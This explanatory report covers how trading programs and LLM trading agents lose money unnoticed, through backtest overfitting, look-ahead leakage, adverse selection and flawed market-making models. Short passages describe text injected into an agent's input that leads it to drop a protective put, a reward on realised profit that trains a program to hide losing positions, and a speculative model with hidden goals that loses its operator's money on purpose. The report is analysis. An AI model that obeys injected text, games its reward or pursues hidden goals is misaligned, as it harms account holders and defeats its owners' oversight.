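# How AI trading systems can lose money without being noticed

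## How automated trading systems make and lose money

An automated trading system is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market and either sends the orders itself or passes them to a person to send. The simplest systems follow a fixed rule, such as buying a share whenever its price falls 5% in a day. Others quote prices to buyers and sellers many times a second. Since 2026, customers of several retail brokers have also been able to connect an AI model to their accounts and let it trade.

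Any of these programs can lose the capital it trades with. Capital depletion, a persistent fall in that capital, may take minutes or years. People usually notice a loss that takes minutes, but they can miss a slower one if it looks like the ordinary ups and downs of trading or if the program computes its profit wrongly.

### From data to reported profit

Suppose a program trades shares on short-term forecasts. From a share's current price of $50.00, recent trades and news, it forecasts a price of $50.10 in an hour. The forecast gain of ten cents a share is more than its estimate of trading costs, so it sends an order to buy 1,000 shares. Sellers are offering 600 shares at $50.02 and another 400 at $50.04. The order buys them all, and the completed trade, called a fill, has an average price of $50.028 a share. The program then enters 1,000 shares in its position record. An hour later the share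 trades at $50.06, and the program reports a profit of $32.

The trade made money even though the forecast was 4 cents too high, but it would have lost money if the forecast had been 8 cents too high. Trades can also go wrong for other reasons. The price may have arrived late, or someone may have planted the news. The program may order the wrong amount, and in a thin market, filling the order may cost far more than the forecast allowed for. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, warned of several such failures when it opened its platform to customers' AI agents in May. It wrote that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on incomplete or outdated information.

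Errors in the position record are particularly hard to notice. Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares, but the message confirming the purchase goes missing. The record still shows zero, so the program buys another 1,000 shares, and this time the confirmation arrives. The account now holds 2,000 shares, but the record shows 1,000. If the price falls by a dollar, the account loses $2,000 while the program reports a loss of $1,000, and any risk check that uses the same record also counts only half the shares. Only a comparison with the broker's books reveals the missing shares. Agents built on large language models can make a similar mistake. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* describes a December 2025 study in which an agent kept making decisions about a holding it had already sold.

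### One buy and one sell

A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell the same asset and earns the difference between the two prices. For example, if the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices for a share is $100.00, the market maker might bid $99.95 and ask $100.05. The half-spread is the distance from each quote to the midpoint, here 5 cents.

Someone sells the market maker 100 shares at $99.95. Its inventory, the position its trades have left it with, is now 100 shares. With the middle still at $100.00, those shares are worth $5 more than they cost. That $5 is unrealised profit, a gain on paper that the next price move can wipe out. Later, someone else buys the 100 shares at $100.05. The inventory returns to zero and the market maker has a realised profit of $10.

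Now suppose the seller knew of bad news. Within a minute of the first trade, the middle falls to $99.80, and the market maker lowers its asking price to $99.85. If a buyer takes the shares at that price, the round trip loses $10. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed traders to accept a quote just when it is wrong, and have modelled it formally since the 1980s.

To see how much of this is going on, traders compute a mark-out: the profit or loss on a single trade, measured against the market price a fixed time later. If the middle stays put, buying at $99.95 has a one-minute mark-out of plus 5 cents a share. If the seller was informed and the middle falls to $99.80, it is minus 15 cents. When a fraction *p* of all trades comes from informed traders, the average mark-out in cents is

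5(1 − *p*) − 15*p* = 5 − 20*p*.

A market maker that gains 5 cents a share on uninformed trades and loses 15 cents a share on informed ones breaks even when a quarter of its trades are informed. At 20% it earns an average of one cent a share, and at 30% it loses one cent. On a million shares a day, that is a gain or loss of $10,000. In both cases at least 70% of trades show a gain of 5 cents a share, so most single trades look the same whether the market maker is making or losing money overall.

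Reports that count only realised profit can hide a large loss. Suppose the market maker earns $30 on three round trips but still holds 100 shares that it bought at $99.95 and that now trade at $99.45. It has a realised profit of $30 and an unrealised loss of $50, so its capital has shrunk by $20. A program that sells positions that have gained and keeps those that have fallen can hide losses this way for a long time, because its realised profit keeps rising.

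### Measuring return and risk

The usual yardstick for a trading strategy is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns.

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If a strategy returns 10% a year on average with a standard deviation of 12%, and safe government bills pay 4%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Borrowing at the risk-free rate to double every position doubles both the excess return and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore measures how steady the excess return is but doesn't show how much of the capital is at stake.

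Drawdown, the fall in value from the highest point so far, is closer to what an owner of the money feels. An account that grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and then drops to $90,000 is in a 25% drawdown, although it is only 10% below where it began. It needs a gain of a third to get back to its peak.

Both measures are calculated from past results, so they can miss tail risk, the risk of a rare and very large loss. Selling put options carries this risk. A put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, up to a set date. The seller collects a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the holder asks. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, for a net receipt of $100. If the share price stays above $100, the trader keeps the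 $100. If the price collapses, the second put limits the loss to $400. Without the second put, the same position can lose $9,900.

In calm months the unprotected position earns at least as much as the protected one because it avoids the cost of protection. Its record of frequent small gains therefore looks better until the month the share collapses. Wang and Saxena mention a fund that sold unprotected options on natural gas. After the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that they had lost their balances and might owe its clearing broker more money.

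### Rules, training and language models

A rule-based algorithm trades according to rules that a person has written. If the program buys when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average, anyone with the code and the price data can work out why it bought on a given morning. The rule may be poor, but it stays the same until somebody edits it.

In systems trained on data, the designer chooses a type of model and a measure of success, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, perhaps millions of them, until the model scores well on past data. Often the model only predicts something, such as the next hour's return, and separate code turns the prediction into orders. In reinforcement learning, the program learns which orders to place by trying them in a simulated or real market. It receives a numerical reward after each step and shifts towards behaviour that raises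 the total. Nobody specifies that behaviour in advance, so it depends heavily on the reward formula.

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads market information, decides on orders and may also send them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, distinguish these agents from conventional algorithms by their ability to take in context through ordinary language. An agent can read a company filing or a news story and act on it. Many recent designs divide the work among several copies of a model, which act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader and pass text to one another.

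An LLM agent can react to a sentence in a press release, unlike a rule that compares two averages, but this flexibility adds risks. The text the agent retrieves enters the same input as its owner's instructions, so the agent may treat that text as instructions too. The agent's stated reasons are also a less reliable guide to its behavior than code is, because the same model may decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. In practice, trading systems combine these types. For example, a language model may pick the strategy while a fixed rule splits the order into smaller pieces and a trained model predicts the cost of each.

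### Four causes of capital depletion

The market maker with the 5-cent half-spread can lose a cent a share for quite different reasons.

A trading program may lose money because it misjudges its customers. For example, if it estimates that 20% of trades are informed when the true share is 30%, it can quote prices that it expects to earn a cent but that lose a cent. This is estimation error, which means the system has the right objective but wrongly forecasts returns, costs or risk.

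A trading system can also lose money when its forecasts are excellent but its objective is badly chosen. If it is trained by reinforcement learning with realised profit as the reward, selling a losing position lowers the reward, but holding it does not. Training will tend to produce a program that almost never sells at a loss, and its reward can rise while its capital shrinks. According to Finder, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that oversees American brokers, cautioned in its 2026 oversight report that misaligned reward functions could lead an AI agent to optimise for decisions that hurt investors.

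Outside manipulation is a third cause. Someone places orders they mean to cancel, or publishes a false story, and the market maker lowers its quotes and sells too cheaply. Its objective is sound, and its forecasts would have been fine on honest data. An attacker may need to change very little, as the options trade above shows. In the attack Wang and Saxena describe, text presents the protective put as a drag on returns, and the agent leaves it out. The agent's view of the share doesn't change, but its worst-case loss rises from $400 to $9,900.

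The last and most speculative of the four causes is that a system might have goals of its own. Training can in principle leave a model with a goal that nobody wrote into its reward, and the model might then lose its operator's money on purpose, for example by trading at bad prices with an account it favours.

A trading system is misaligned in the strict sense only when it pursues something other than what its operator wants, either because its objective was badly chosen or because it has goals of its own. A mistaken or deceived program still pursues what the operator wants, but does it badly. These problems need different remedies. More and better data will help a market maker that misjudges its customers, but the same data will make a program that maximises realised profit better at keeping losing positions open so that the losses aren't realised.

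These kinds of failure are not always easy to distinguish. A program that trades too often because it forecasts trading costs of zero has made an estimation error, while one whose reward leaves out those costs has a badly chosen objective. Both may send exactly the same orders, so an account statement, which lists trades and balances, cannot show which fault is present. Someone has to examine the forecasts, the reward and the inputs to find out.

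### AI agents at retail brokers by late 2026

Banks and funds have run rule-based and trained systems for decades, but LLM trading agents reached the general public within a few months. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, reports that such packaged products were almost absent in mid-2025, and that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live accounts between January and June 2026. Most used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets a broker offer functions such as "show positions" or "place order" to whichever AI model the customer prefers.

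*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) tests 14 brokers for the American market, seven of which ran their own MCP server by November. These seven differ in whether a person must approve each order. TradeStation requires it. At Public, the customer approves a strategy once and the agent then trades unattended. Interactive Brokers also required approval at first, promising in a summer version of *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that an agent's instructions "never become orders automatically". On October 21, it began allowing clients who have approved at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks to let the agent send orders on its own from a separately funded part of the account (Inskip, 2026).

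Hobbyists and small developers are also building agents. Wang and Saxena found 215 public code repositories for options-trading agents, 198 of them created in 2026. However, 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest, and most of the repositories have no visible following. They examined 26 systems in detail, including eight brokers' interfaces, and 17 could execute trades without requiring any human step. Academic prototypes are further from live trading. Wang and Saxena's other study covered 15 published designs, of which seven came with code, and none of that code could execute an order.

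The best figures on the use of trading agents come from Robinhood, which let customers connect outside agents in May, at first for shares only and from a dedicated account. On September 29 Robinhood (2026) stated that over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, repeated both numbers in Fortune but described the 30 million as transactions. Robinhood's wording covers any use of a tool, which would include looking up a price. The average is about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for look-ups but very unlikely for trades.

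Robinhood's agentic accounts still hold small sums. In late October its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said they held over $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per customer, using the September count of customers, and less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The September announcement also introduced an agent inside the Robinhood app that needs no technical setup, for a customer base that Roberts puts at roughly 29 million. The rollout was still under way in early November, Inskip noted. Robinhood's terms leave customers to monitor outside agents themselves, since the company does not supervise, monitor or audit those agents and accepts no responsibility for their losses.

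## Why models promise higher returns than they earn

Before giving a trading program any money, its developer usually runs a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past data. Backtests tend to overstate returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, cite figures for all the exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) launched in the United States from 1993 to 2014. The strategies behind these funds earned an average excess return of about 5% a year in backtests, but roughly zero after launch.

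The overestimate leads owners to invest in a worthless strategy. It also makes the later loss harder to recognise, because an owner who trusts the backtest will blame a bad year on bad luck.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on five years of data and keeps the one with the highest measured Sharpe ratio. Some of the strategies will have done well over those five years by chance, and the researcher has picked the luckiest.

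Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how good the luckiest will look. For *N* independent strategies without skill, tested on *y* years of data,

expected best annual Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Here γ (about 0.577) and *e* (about 2.718) are mathematical constants, and *Z*⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. The factor 1/√*y* is the typical error in a Sharpe ratio estimated from *y* years of returns. The expression in square brackets is how far the luckiest of *N* strategies lands above the average, measured in units of that error.

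For 1,000 strategies, the two values of *Z*⁻¹ are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to 3.26. Dividing by √5 gives 1.46. If the chosen strategy's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, the backtest shows a return of 14.6% a year above the risk-free rate, but the researcher should expect to earn no more than the risk-free rate, even before trading costs.

Far fewer attempts can still mislead. By the same formula, the best of ten worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on one year of data. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect to find one with a ratio of at least 1. More data helps, but slowly. Keeping the expected best ratio among 1,000 worthless strategies down to 1 takes 10.6 years of data.

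Trying 1,000 versions of a trading rule is easy. Bailey and López de Prado describe a rule that buys shares on one fixed day of the month and sells them on another. There are 435 ways to choose the two days, and varying the shares or the test period adds more versions. The 435 versions overlap, so they count as fewer than 435 independent trials, but each one still raises the chance that some version looks profitable by luck.

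A common safeguard is to hold back part of the data, develop the strategy on the rest and test it once on the part held back. This works if the researcher tests only once. If the strategy fails and the researcher tests another version on the same held-back data, that data becomes part of the search for a strategy. Bailey and colleagues object that the method does not account for the number of earlier attempts.

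### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It compares the observed Sharpe ratio with the one that the best of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to reach, and asks whether the gap is large for the amount of data:

deflated Sharpe ratio = *Z*[(*SR* − *SR*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* · *SR* + ¼(*k* − 1) · *SR*²)].

*SR* is the observed daily Sharpe ratio and *T* is the number of days. *SR*₀ is the hurdle, which is the expression in square brackets from the earlier formula, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. The skewness *s* is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis *k* rises with the share of extreme days. *Z* converts the result into a probability.

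The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives the example of a strategy whose annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 looks excellent. A researcher chose it from 100 trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5, using 1,250 days of returns with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. With these figures, the hurdle is about 1.8 a year and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the hurdle would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.9999.

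How much the results vary between trials also matters. A variance of 0.2, about what chance alone produces over 1,250 days, would raise the figure in this example to 0.99. The calculation therefore needs the returns of every version tried, including the failures, and an estimate of how many versions were independent. Outsiders seldom have any of this information, since analysts rarely report how many versions they tested. When the developer of an LLM trading agent rewords the prompt, swaps the model or changes the list of shares after a poor backtest, testing the new version is also another trial, which the developer may not think to count.

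Even a correctly computed figure is easy to misread. The blog post takes 0.90 to mean a 90% chance that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio, but it is the chance that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.8 would have scored below 2.5. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors. The difference is large when good strategies are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 strategies work, and a test passes all 20 along with 5% of the worthless ones. Then 49 of the 69 strategies that pass are worthless.

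### What happened to 888 backtested algorithms

The largest direct comparison of backtests with later results is *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). It compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later data. The algorithms came from Quantopian, a company that let amateurs write and test trading algorithms online until it closed in 2020. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio.

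That number somewhat overstates how poorly backtests reveal an algorithm's quality. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a typical error of about 1.4, so even a backtest that revealed an algorithm's true quality would have predicted the later ratio poorly. The study also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short. This is harder to attribute to noise, because short samples would make every algorithm's later results less precise but wouldn't make the heavily tested ones fall further short.

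Academic research has the same problem. Hou, Xue and Zhang, as summarised by Bailey and López de Prado, retested 452 published signals said to predict share returns. After they removed the smallest companies, 65% of the signals failed an ordinary significance test, and 82% failed a stricter one that partly allows for the number of signals researchers had tried.

### Models that remember the test period

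Language models can draw on memorized market history during a backtest, a problem that older trading programs mostly lack. A rule that compares two moving averages contains no information about 2023, but a language model trained in 2024 has been trained on text saying that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023, and why. If a developer tests the model on 2023 data, it can use that information to buy Nvidia. This is called look-ahead leakage, which means that a backtest uses information that was not available at the simulated date.

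Leakage can also come through the data feed. Many agents search a database of news before deciding. If the database records only the date of an evening story, an agent simulating that morning may retrieve it. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies two published designs that are open to this error. Developers can fix it with accurate timestamps, but these don't prevent leakage from what the model has already learned.

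Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't help either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, describes a test built on events that nobody could have predicted. Such instructions made no difference in the test, but using models trained only on earlier text solved the problem. Another study in the survey found that models could recall exact index levels and returns from before their training cutoff (the date their training data ends), but none from after it.

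In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a backtest might gain when the model has already read about the period it trades in. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, and had them trade Nasdaq-100 shares in two half-year periods. The market rose 13.8% in the first, in mid-2021, and 13.4% in the second, in late 2024, which the model could not have read about. All five agents did worse in the second period, with Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower and total returns 50% to 72% lower.

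The same team also asked three models 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. The models' average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares had reacted to events. In another experiment, the researchers removed news from the agents' inputs or replaced price histories with random ones. The FinMem agent left 82% of its predictions unchanged, and even the most responsive agent left 69% unchanged.

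The recall test is the most convincing of the three, because nobody can work out a closing price from general knowledge. The test with altered inputs is more ambiguous, since an agent that rightly ignores an unimportant indicator will also keep its prediction when that indicator changes. The fall in returns could also have causes other than the model's memory, because late 2024 differed from mid-2021 in other ways, even though the market rose by similar amounts. A drop of 50% to 72% still leaves a positive return wherever the earlier one was positive, although Li, Zeng and colleagues write that the returns collapse to a statistical zero.

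*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) turns the before-and-after comparison into a standard test. It computes how far an agent beats a buy-and-hold investor before and after the cutoff, then subtracts the first figure from the second. An agent that wins by 12 percentage points before the cutoff and by 2 after it scores −10, which suggests leakage. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cautions that such comparisons alone cannot separate leakage from skill, since a real skill may also stop working when the market changes.

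Comparing cases by how familiar they are to the model can help separate leakage from a change in the market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study that estimated, for each company and date, how likely the outcome was to have been in the model's training data. Forecasts were better where that likelihood was high, and the pattern vanished after the model's training cutoff. A general change in the market would not easily explain that. The survey also covers a case in which a model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its performance more than knowledge of later events improved it, so leakage doesn't always raise returns.

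A test period that falls after one model's training cutoff soon falls before the cutoffs of newer models, because developers train them on more recent text. *LiveOption* (2026) tests eight models on options trades with 2025 data. Two have cutoffs before 2025, one has a cutoff during that year, and one has a cutoff in January 2026. The vendors of the other four publish no cutoff. The benchmark hides later prices and news from the agents at every step, but *LiveOption* does not claim that its test period is free of leakage.

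### Twenty years instead of six months

Early LLM agents looked good partly because of leakage and partly because their developers tested them briefly, on a few well-known shares. FinMem's test covered five shares over six months, and the test of TradingAgents, a team of cooperating models, covered three shares over three months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a system for testing such strategies over longer periods.

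FinMem's developers reported that their trading agent returned 62% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In a repeat of that test, the agent made 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both results beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%. On Microsoft, the developers had reported a gain of 23%, but one rerun made 13% and the other lost 7%, while holding the shares made 21%.

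FINSABER then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. It drew shares from the companies that belonged to the S&P 500 index at the time, including those that later left the stock market. This avoids survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that did well enough to survive. The momentum shares in the table are those that had recently risen. A bull year is one in which the index gained at least 20%, and a bear year is one in which it lost at least 20%.

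| FINSABER results, 2004–2024 | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, random shares | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Annual return, random shares | 6.7% | 4.5% | −0.1% |
| Sharpe ratio, momentum shares | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Annual return, momentum shares | 9.9% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Sharpe ratio, bull years | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Sharpe ratio, bear years | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

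Both agents had lower Sharpe ratios than buy and hold in every row. FinAgent earned a higher return on momentum shares, but much less steadily. To see whether this was skill, Li, Kim and colleagues split the agents' returns into beta, the part that comes from moving with the market, and alpha, the part that doesn't. FinAgent's alpha on momentum shares was 6.6% a year, which would be impressive if it were reliable, but the *p*-value was 0.35, meaning that an agent with no alpha would produce a result at least that far from zero about a third of the time. The bear-year figures rest on very little data, because only 2008 clearly meets the definition in these two decades and 2022 is borderline.

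GPT-4o's training data covered most of this period, and FINSABER did nothing to remove what the model had memorized. Li, Kim and colleagues point out that this leakage should have helped the agents, but the agents still trailed. This seems inconsistent with the large effect of leakage in *Profit Mirage*. A possible explanation is that a model has memorized far more about Tesla in 2022 than about a randomly chosen industrial company in 2007.

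Newer tests have found similar results. In StockBench, a benchmark described in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, most agents failed to beat buy and hold on Dow Jones shares from March to July 2025. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, from November 2026, replays headlines by the minute of publication and checks each run for look-ahead. It concludes that the agents' returns come from exposure to the market, not from beating it. However, the same paper cites evidence of real forecasting ability. GPT's ratings of headlines published after its training cutoff predicted how prices drifted afterwards, especially for small companies, whose shares cost more to trade.

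### Changing markets and missing costs

A strategy can pass all of these checks and still earn less than expected, because the pattern it relies on may fade. An old example is pairs trading, in which a trader picks two shares that usually move together and, when they drift apart, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. A well-known study found the method profitable over 40 years of data. Li, Kim and colleagues recount that later researchers extended the record to 48 years and found that the profits had declined.

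Publishing a trading pattern can make it unprofitable, because other traders read about it and compete the profit away. Bailey and López de Prado accept that this happens, but think that most published patterns that later fail were flukes from the start. If a real pattern has faded, retraining the model on recent data may uncover a new one, but retraining after a fluke only starts another search for flukes.

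Costs are simpler to calculate, but developers still leave them out. A strategy that earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate before costs, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1 in a backtest that ignores costs. If it replaces its whole portfolio every week, and selling the old shares costs 0.1% of their value and buying the new ones another 0.1%, it pays 10.4% a year in trading costs. Its excess return is then −0.4% and its Sharpe ratio about −0.04.

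Earlier studies of LLM agents often omitted exact trading costs, so FINSABER charged a typical American broker's commission of about half a cent a share, with a minimum of 99 cents an order. FinMem traded so often that commissions took five to nine times the proportion they took from FinAgent. Large orders also move the price against the trader, and simulators may fill market makers' orders that would go unfilled in a real market.

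Anyone who trades with an LLM agent also has to pay for the model. The cost may be trivial for a fund, but the average agentic account at Robinhood held only about $1,700 in the autumn of 2026. A customer with that much money and a model bill of $10 a month would need to earn 7% a year to cover the bill.

### Live contests

Live trading removes the leakage problem because future prices cannot be in a model's training data. When the money is real, it also brings in trading costs and changing markets. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%. LiveTradeBench, also from 2025, tested 21 models for 50 days using live prices but simulated portfolios. The models traded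 American shares and contracts in prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both tests with much more capable ones.

Such runs are too short to rank models by skill. The typical error in an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2 after 50 trading days and about 4.6 after two and a half weeks of round-the-clock crypto trading. A contest also picks the best of many results, as the researcher with 1,000 backtests does. If all 21 models in a 50-day contest had no skill and traded independently, the formula for the best of *N* gives the winner an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 4.3. Models that hold many of the same shares would have more similar results, but the winner would still look highly skilled. Each contest also covers a single stretch of the market, so a model that takes more risk will tend to finish near the top if prices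 rise and near the bottom if they fall.

Short contests are better at exposing dangerous behaviour than at measuring skill. Luck may decide whether a large bet wins, but the model chooses the size of the bet, and a model that loses most of its capital in under three weeks was betting far too much. A few weeks are also enough to show whether an agent trades so often that fees consume its returns, or sends orders by mistake. Skill takes much longer to establish. After six months of live trading, the typical error in the Sharpe ratio is still 1.4, and it takes four years to fall to 0.5.

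## How market makers lose to better-informed traders

Unlike an investor's program, which picks its own trades, a market maker posts prices and lets other traders decide when to accept them. Because of adverse selection, the trades it gets are on average worse than the trades it offered. A simulation that fills quotes at random omits this effect, so it can show a false profit even if the developer tested only one strategy rather than picking the luckiest of many.

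### The break-even half-spread

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1985. In a simple version, a share is worth either $99 or $101 with equal chance, and the market maker doesn't know which. A fraction *m* of traders do know. They buy if the share is worth $101 and sell if it is worth $99. Everyone else buys or sells at random, for reasons such as needing cash.

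An order to buy is therefore evidence that the share is worth $101. If it is, the chance that the next trader buys is (1 + *m*)/2, because all the informed traders and half of the others buy. If the share is worth $99, only half of the uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. Since both values were equally likely beforehand, a share that somebody wants to buy is worth on average

101 × (1 + *m*)/2 + 99 × (1 − *m*)/2 = 100 + *m*.

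A market maker that sells at this price breaks even, and the same reasoning gives a break-even bid of 100 − *m*. The half-spread in dollars equals the share of informed traders: 10 cents if 10% of traders are informed and 30 cents if 30% are. Competition keeps half-spreads near this level because customers go to whoever quotes the better price. *From Glosten-Milgrom to the whole limit order book* (2019) applies the same logic to every price in the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders. Market makers add orders at a price until one more order there would earn nothing on average.

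Suppose a program assumes that 10% of traders are informed and quotes a half-spread of 10 cents, but 30% are actually informed. It gains 10 cents a share on uninformed trades and loses 90 cents a share on informed ones, for an average loss of 20 cents a share (0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.90 = −0.20). In a simulator with no informed traders, the same quotes earn 10 cents a share. After 10,000 shares, the program has made $1,000 in the simulator but lost $2,000 in the real account.

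The wrong assumption also slows the program's reaction to trades. A market maker in this model revises its estimate of the share's value after every trade. After five more buys than sells, a program that correctly assumes 30% of traders are informed estimates the value at $100.91, while a program that assumes 10% estimates it at $100.46. If the share is worth $101, the second program therefore sells too cheaply for longer.

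Widening the spread helps only up to a point, because it drives away uninformed customers. Suppose half of them refuse to trade at a half-spread of 30 cents. Of every 100 traders, 30 informed and 35 uninformed remain. Informed traders now make up 46% of the total, so the break-even half-spread is 46 cents, which may drive away still more customers. In the worst case, no spread breaks even, and the market maker does best to stop quoting.

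### The Avellaneda–Stoikov quoting rule

Even without informed customers, a market maker can lose money when the price moves against its inventory. Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov modelled this risk in 2008, and many later studies build on their work. In their model, the price moves at random. Orders also arrive at random, and a quote receives fewer of them the further it is from the mid-price.

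Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, describe the resulting rule as a two-step procedure. The market maker first computes a reservation price, which is the middle of the market adjusted for its inventory:

*r* = *s* − *q*γσ²(*T* − *t*).

It then places its bid and ask at equal distances on either side of *r*, with a total gap of

γσ²(*T* − *t*) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/*k*).

Here *s* is the middle of the market and *q* is the inventory, which is negative if the market maker has sold more than it has bought. The volatility σ measures how much the price moves, and *T* − *t* is the time left in the trading period. The designer chooses the risk aversion γ, and a higher value makes results steadier but reduces profit. The parameter *k* measures how quickly orders become less frequent as a quote moves away from the middle. At a distance δ, orders arrive at the rate *A*e^(−*k*δ),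 where *A* is the rate at the middle.

The adjustment in the first formula lowers both quotes when the market maker holds a positive inventory, which makes the market maker more likely to sell and less likely to buy. In the second formula, the first term compensates for the risk of price moves, and the second term balances a larger gain per trade against fewer trades.

If the price is 100, volatility is 2, risk aversion is 0.1, *k* is 1.5 and one full period remains, a market maker with no inventory bids 99.15 and asks 100.85. If it holds two units, its reservation price drops by 0.80, so it bids 98.35 and asks 100.05.

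If the true volatility is 4, the reservation price should fall by 1.60 for each unit held. A program still set to a volatility of 2 lowers it by only 0.40, so it sells off its inventory too slowly and its profit varies more. Its average profit stays the same, because in this model the price is as likely to rise as to fall.

Misjudging the flow of orders reduces average profit. A market maker that ignores risk earns the most on average by quoting 1/*k* away from the mid-price. If it believes that *k* is 1.5 when the true value is 3, it quotes twice as far out as it should and earns 26% less. The arrival rate *A* does not affect the best distance, so a program that overestimates *A* posts the same quotes, but it earns less and takes longer to work off its inventory than it forecast.

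Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such errors. They trained market makers in a market with no price trend and fixed values of *A* and *k*, then tested them in markets where all three varied at random and volatility stayed at 2. Average final wealth did not change, but its variance rose by 98%.

In these examples, a wrong estimate makes the profit smaller or less steady but doesn't turn it into a loss on average, because the model contains no informed traders.

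### Phantom gains

In the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, the price is as likely to rise as to fall after a customer sells to the market maker. In a real market, large sell orders push the price down, so what the market maker has just bought loses value. Law and Viens (2019), in *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model*, use the term "phantom gains" for the profits that appear when a simulator ignores this effect. In their simulation, with settings modelled on a large Nasdaq-100 index fund, ignoring it could overstate a market maker's profit by more than 50%.

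Law and Viens also object that the model leaves out queues. Exchanges usually fill the earliest orders at a given price first. The quoting rule moves the bid and ask whenever the middle of the market moves, so a program that follows it exactly keeps going to the back of the queue. An order at the back often fills only when a large order uses up the whole queue, and the price then moves against the market maker.

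In *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, Lalor and Swishchuk (2024) ran a simple market-making program for one trading day in each of four American futures markets. They used a commercial simulator that fills an order once enough real trades have passed through its place in the queue. They counted a fill as adverse if the next price change went against the market maker. In S&P 500 futures, 767 of 941 fills were adverse, or 82%. The share was 66% in Nasdaq-100 futures, 83% in crude oil and 89% in ten-year Treasury notes.

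When a queue runs out, the price moves whether the last trader was better informed or simply had a lot to sell, so these percentages don't show how many traders were informed. But the market maker's immediate loss is the same in both cases, and a simulator that leaves out such fills will miss it.

The same study ran a textbook market-making strategy on crude oil data, in 330 runs of two minutes each. In the textbook's simulator, the strategy had almost no adverse fills and did reasonably well. In a second simulator, the strategy's order always filled when the price moved through it, and other incoming orders reached it only 20% of the time. In that simulator, 83% of fills were adverse and the strategy did much worse.

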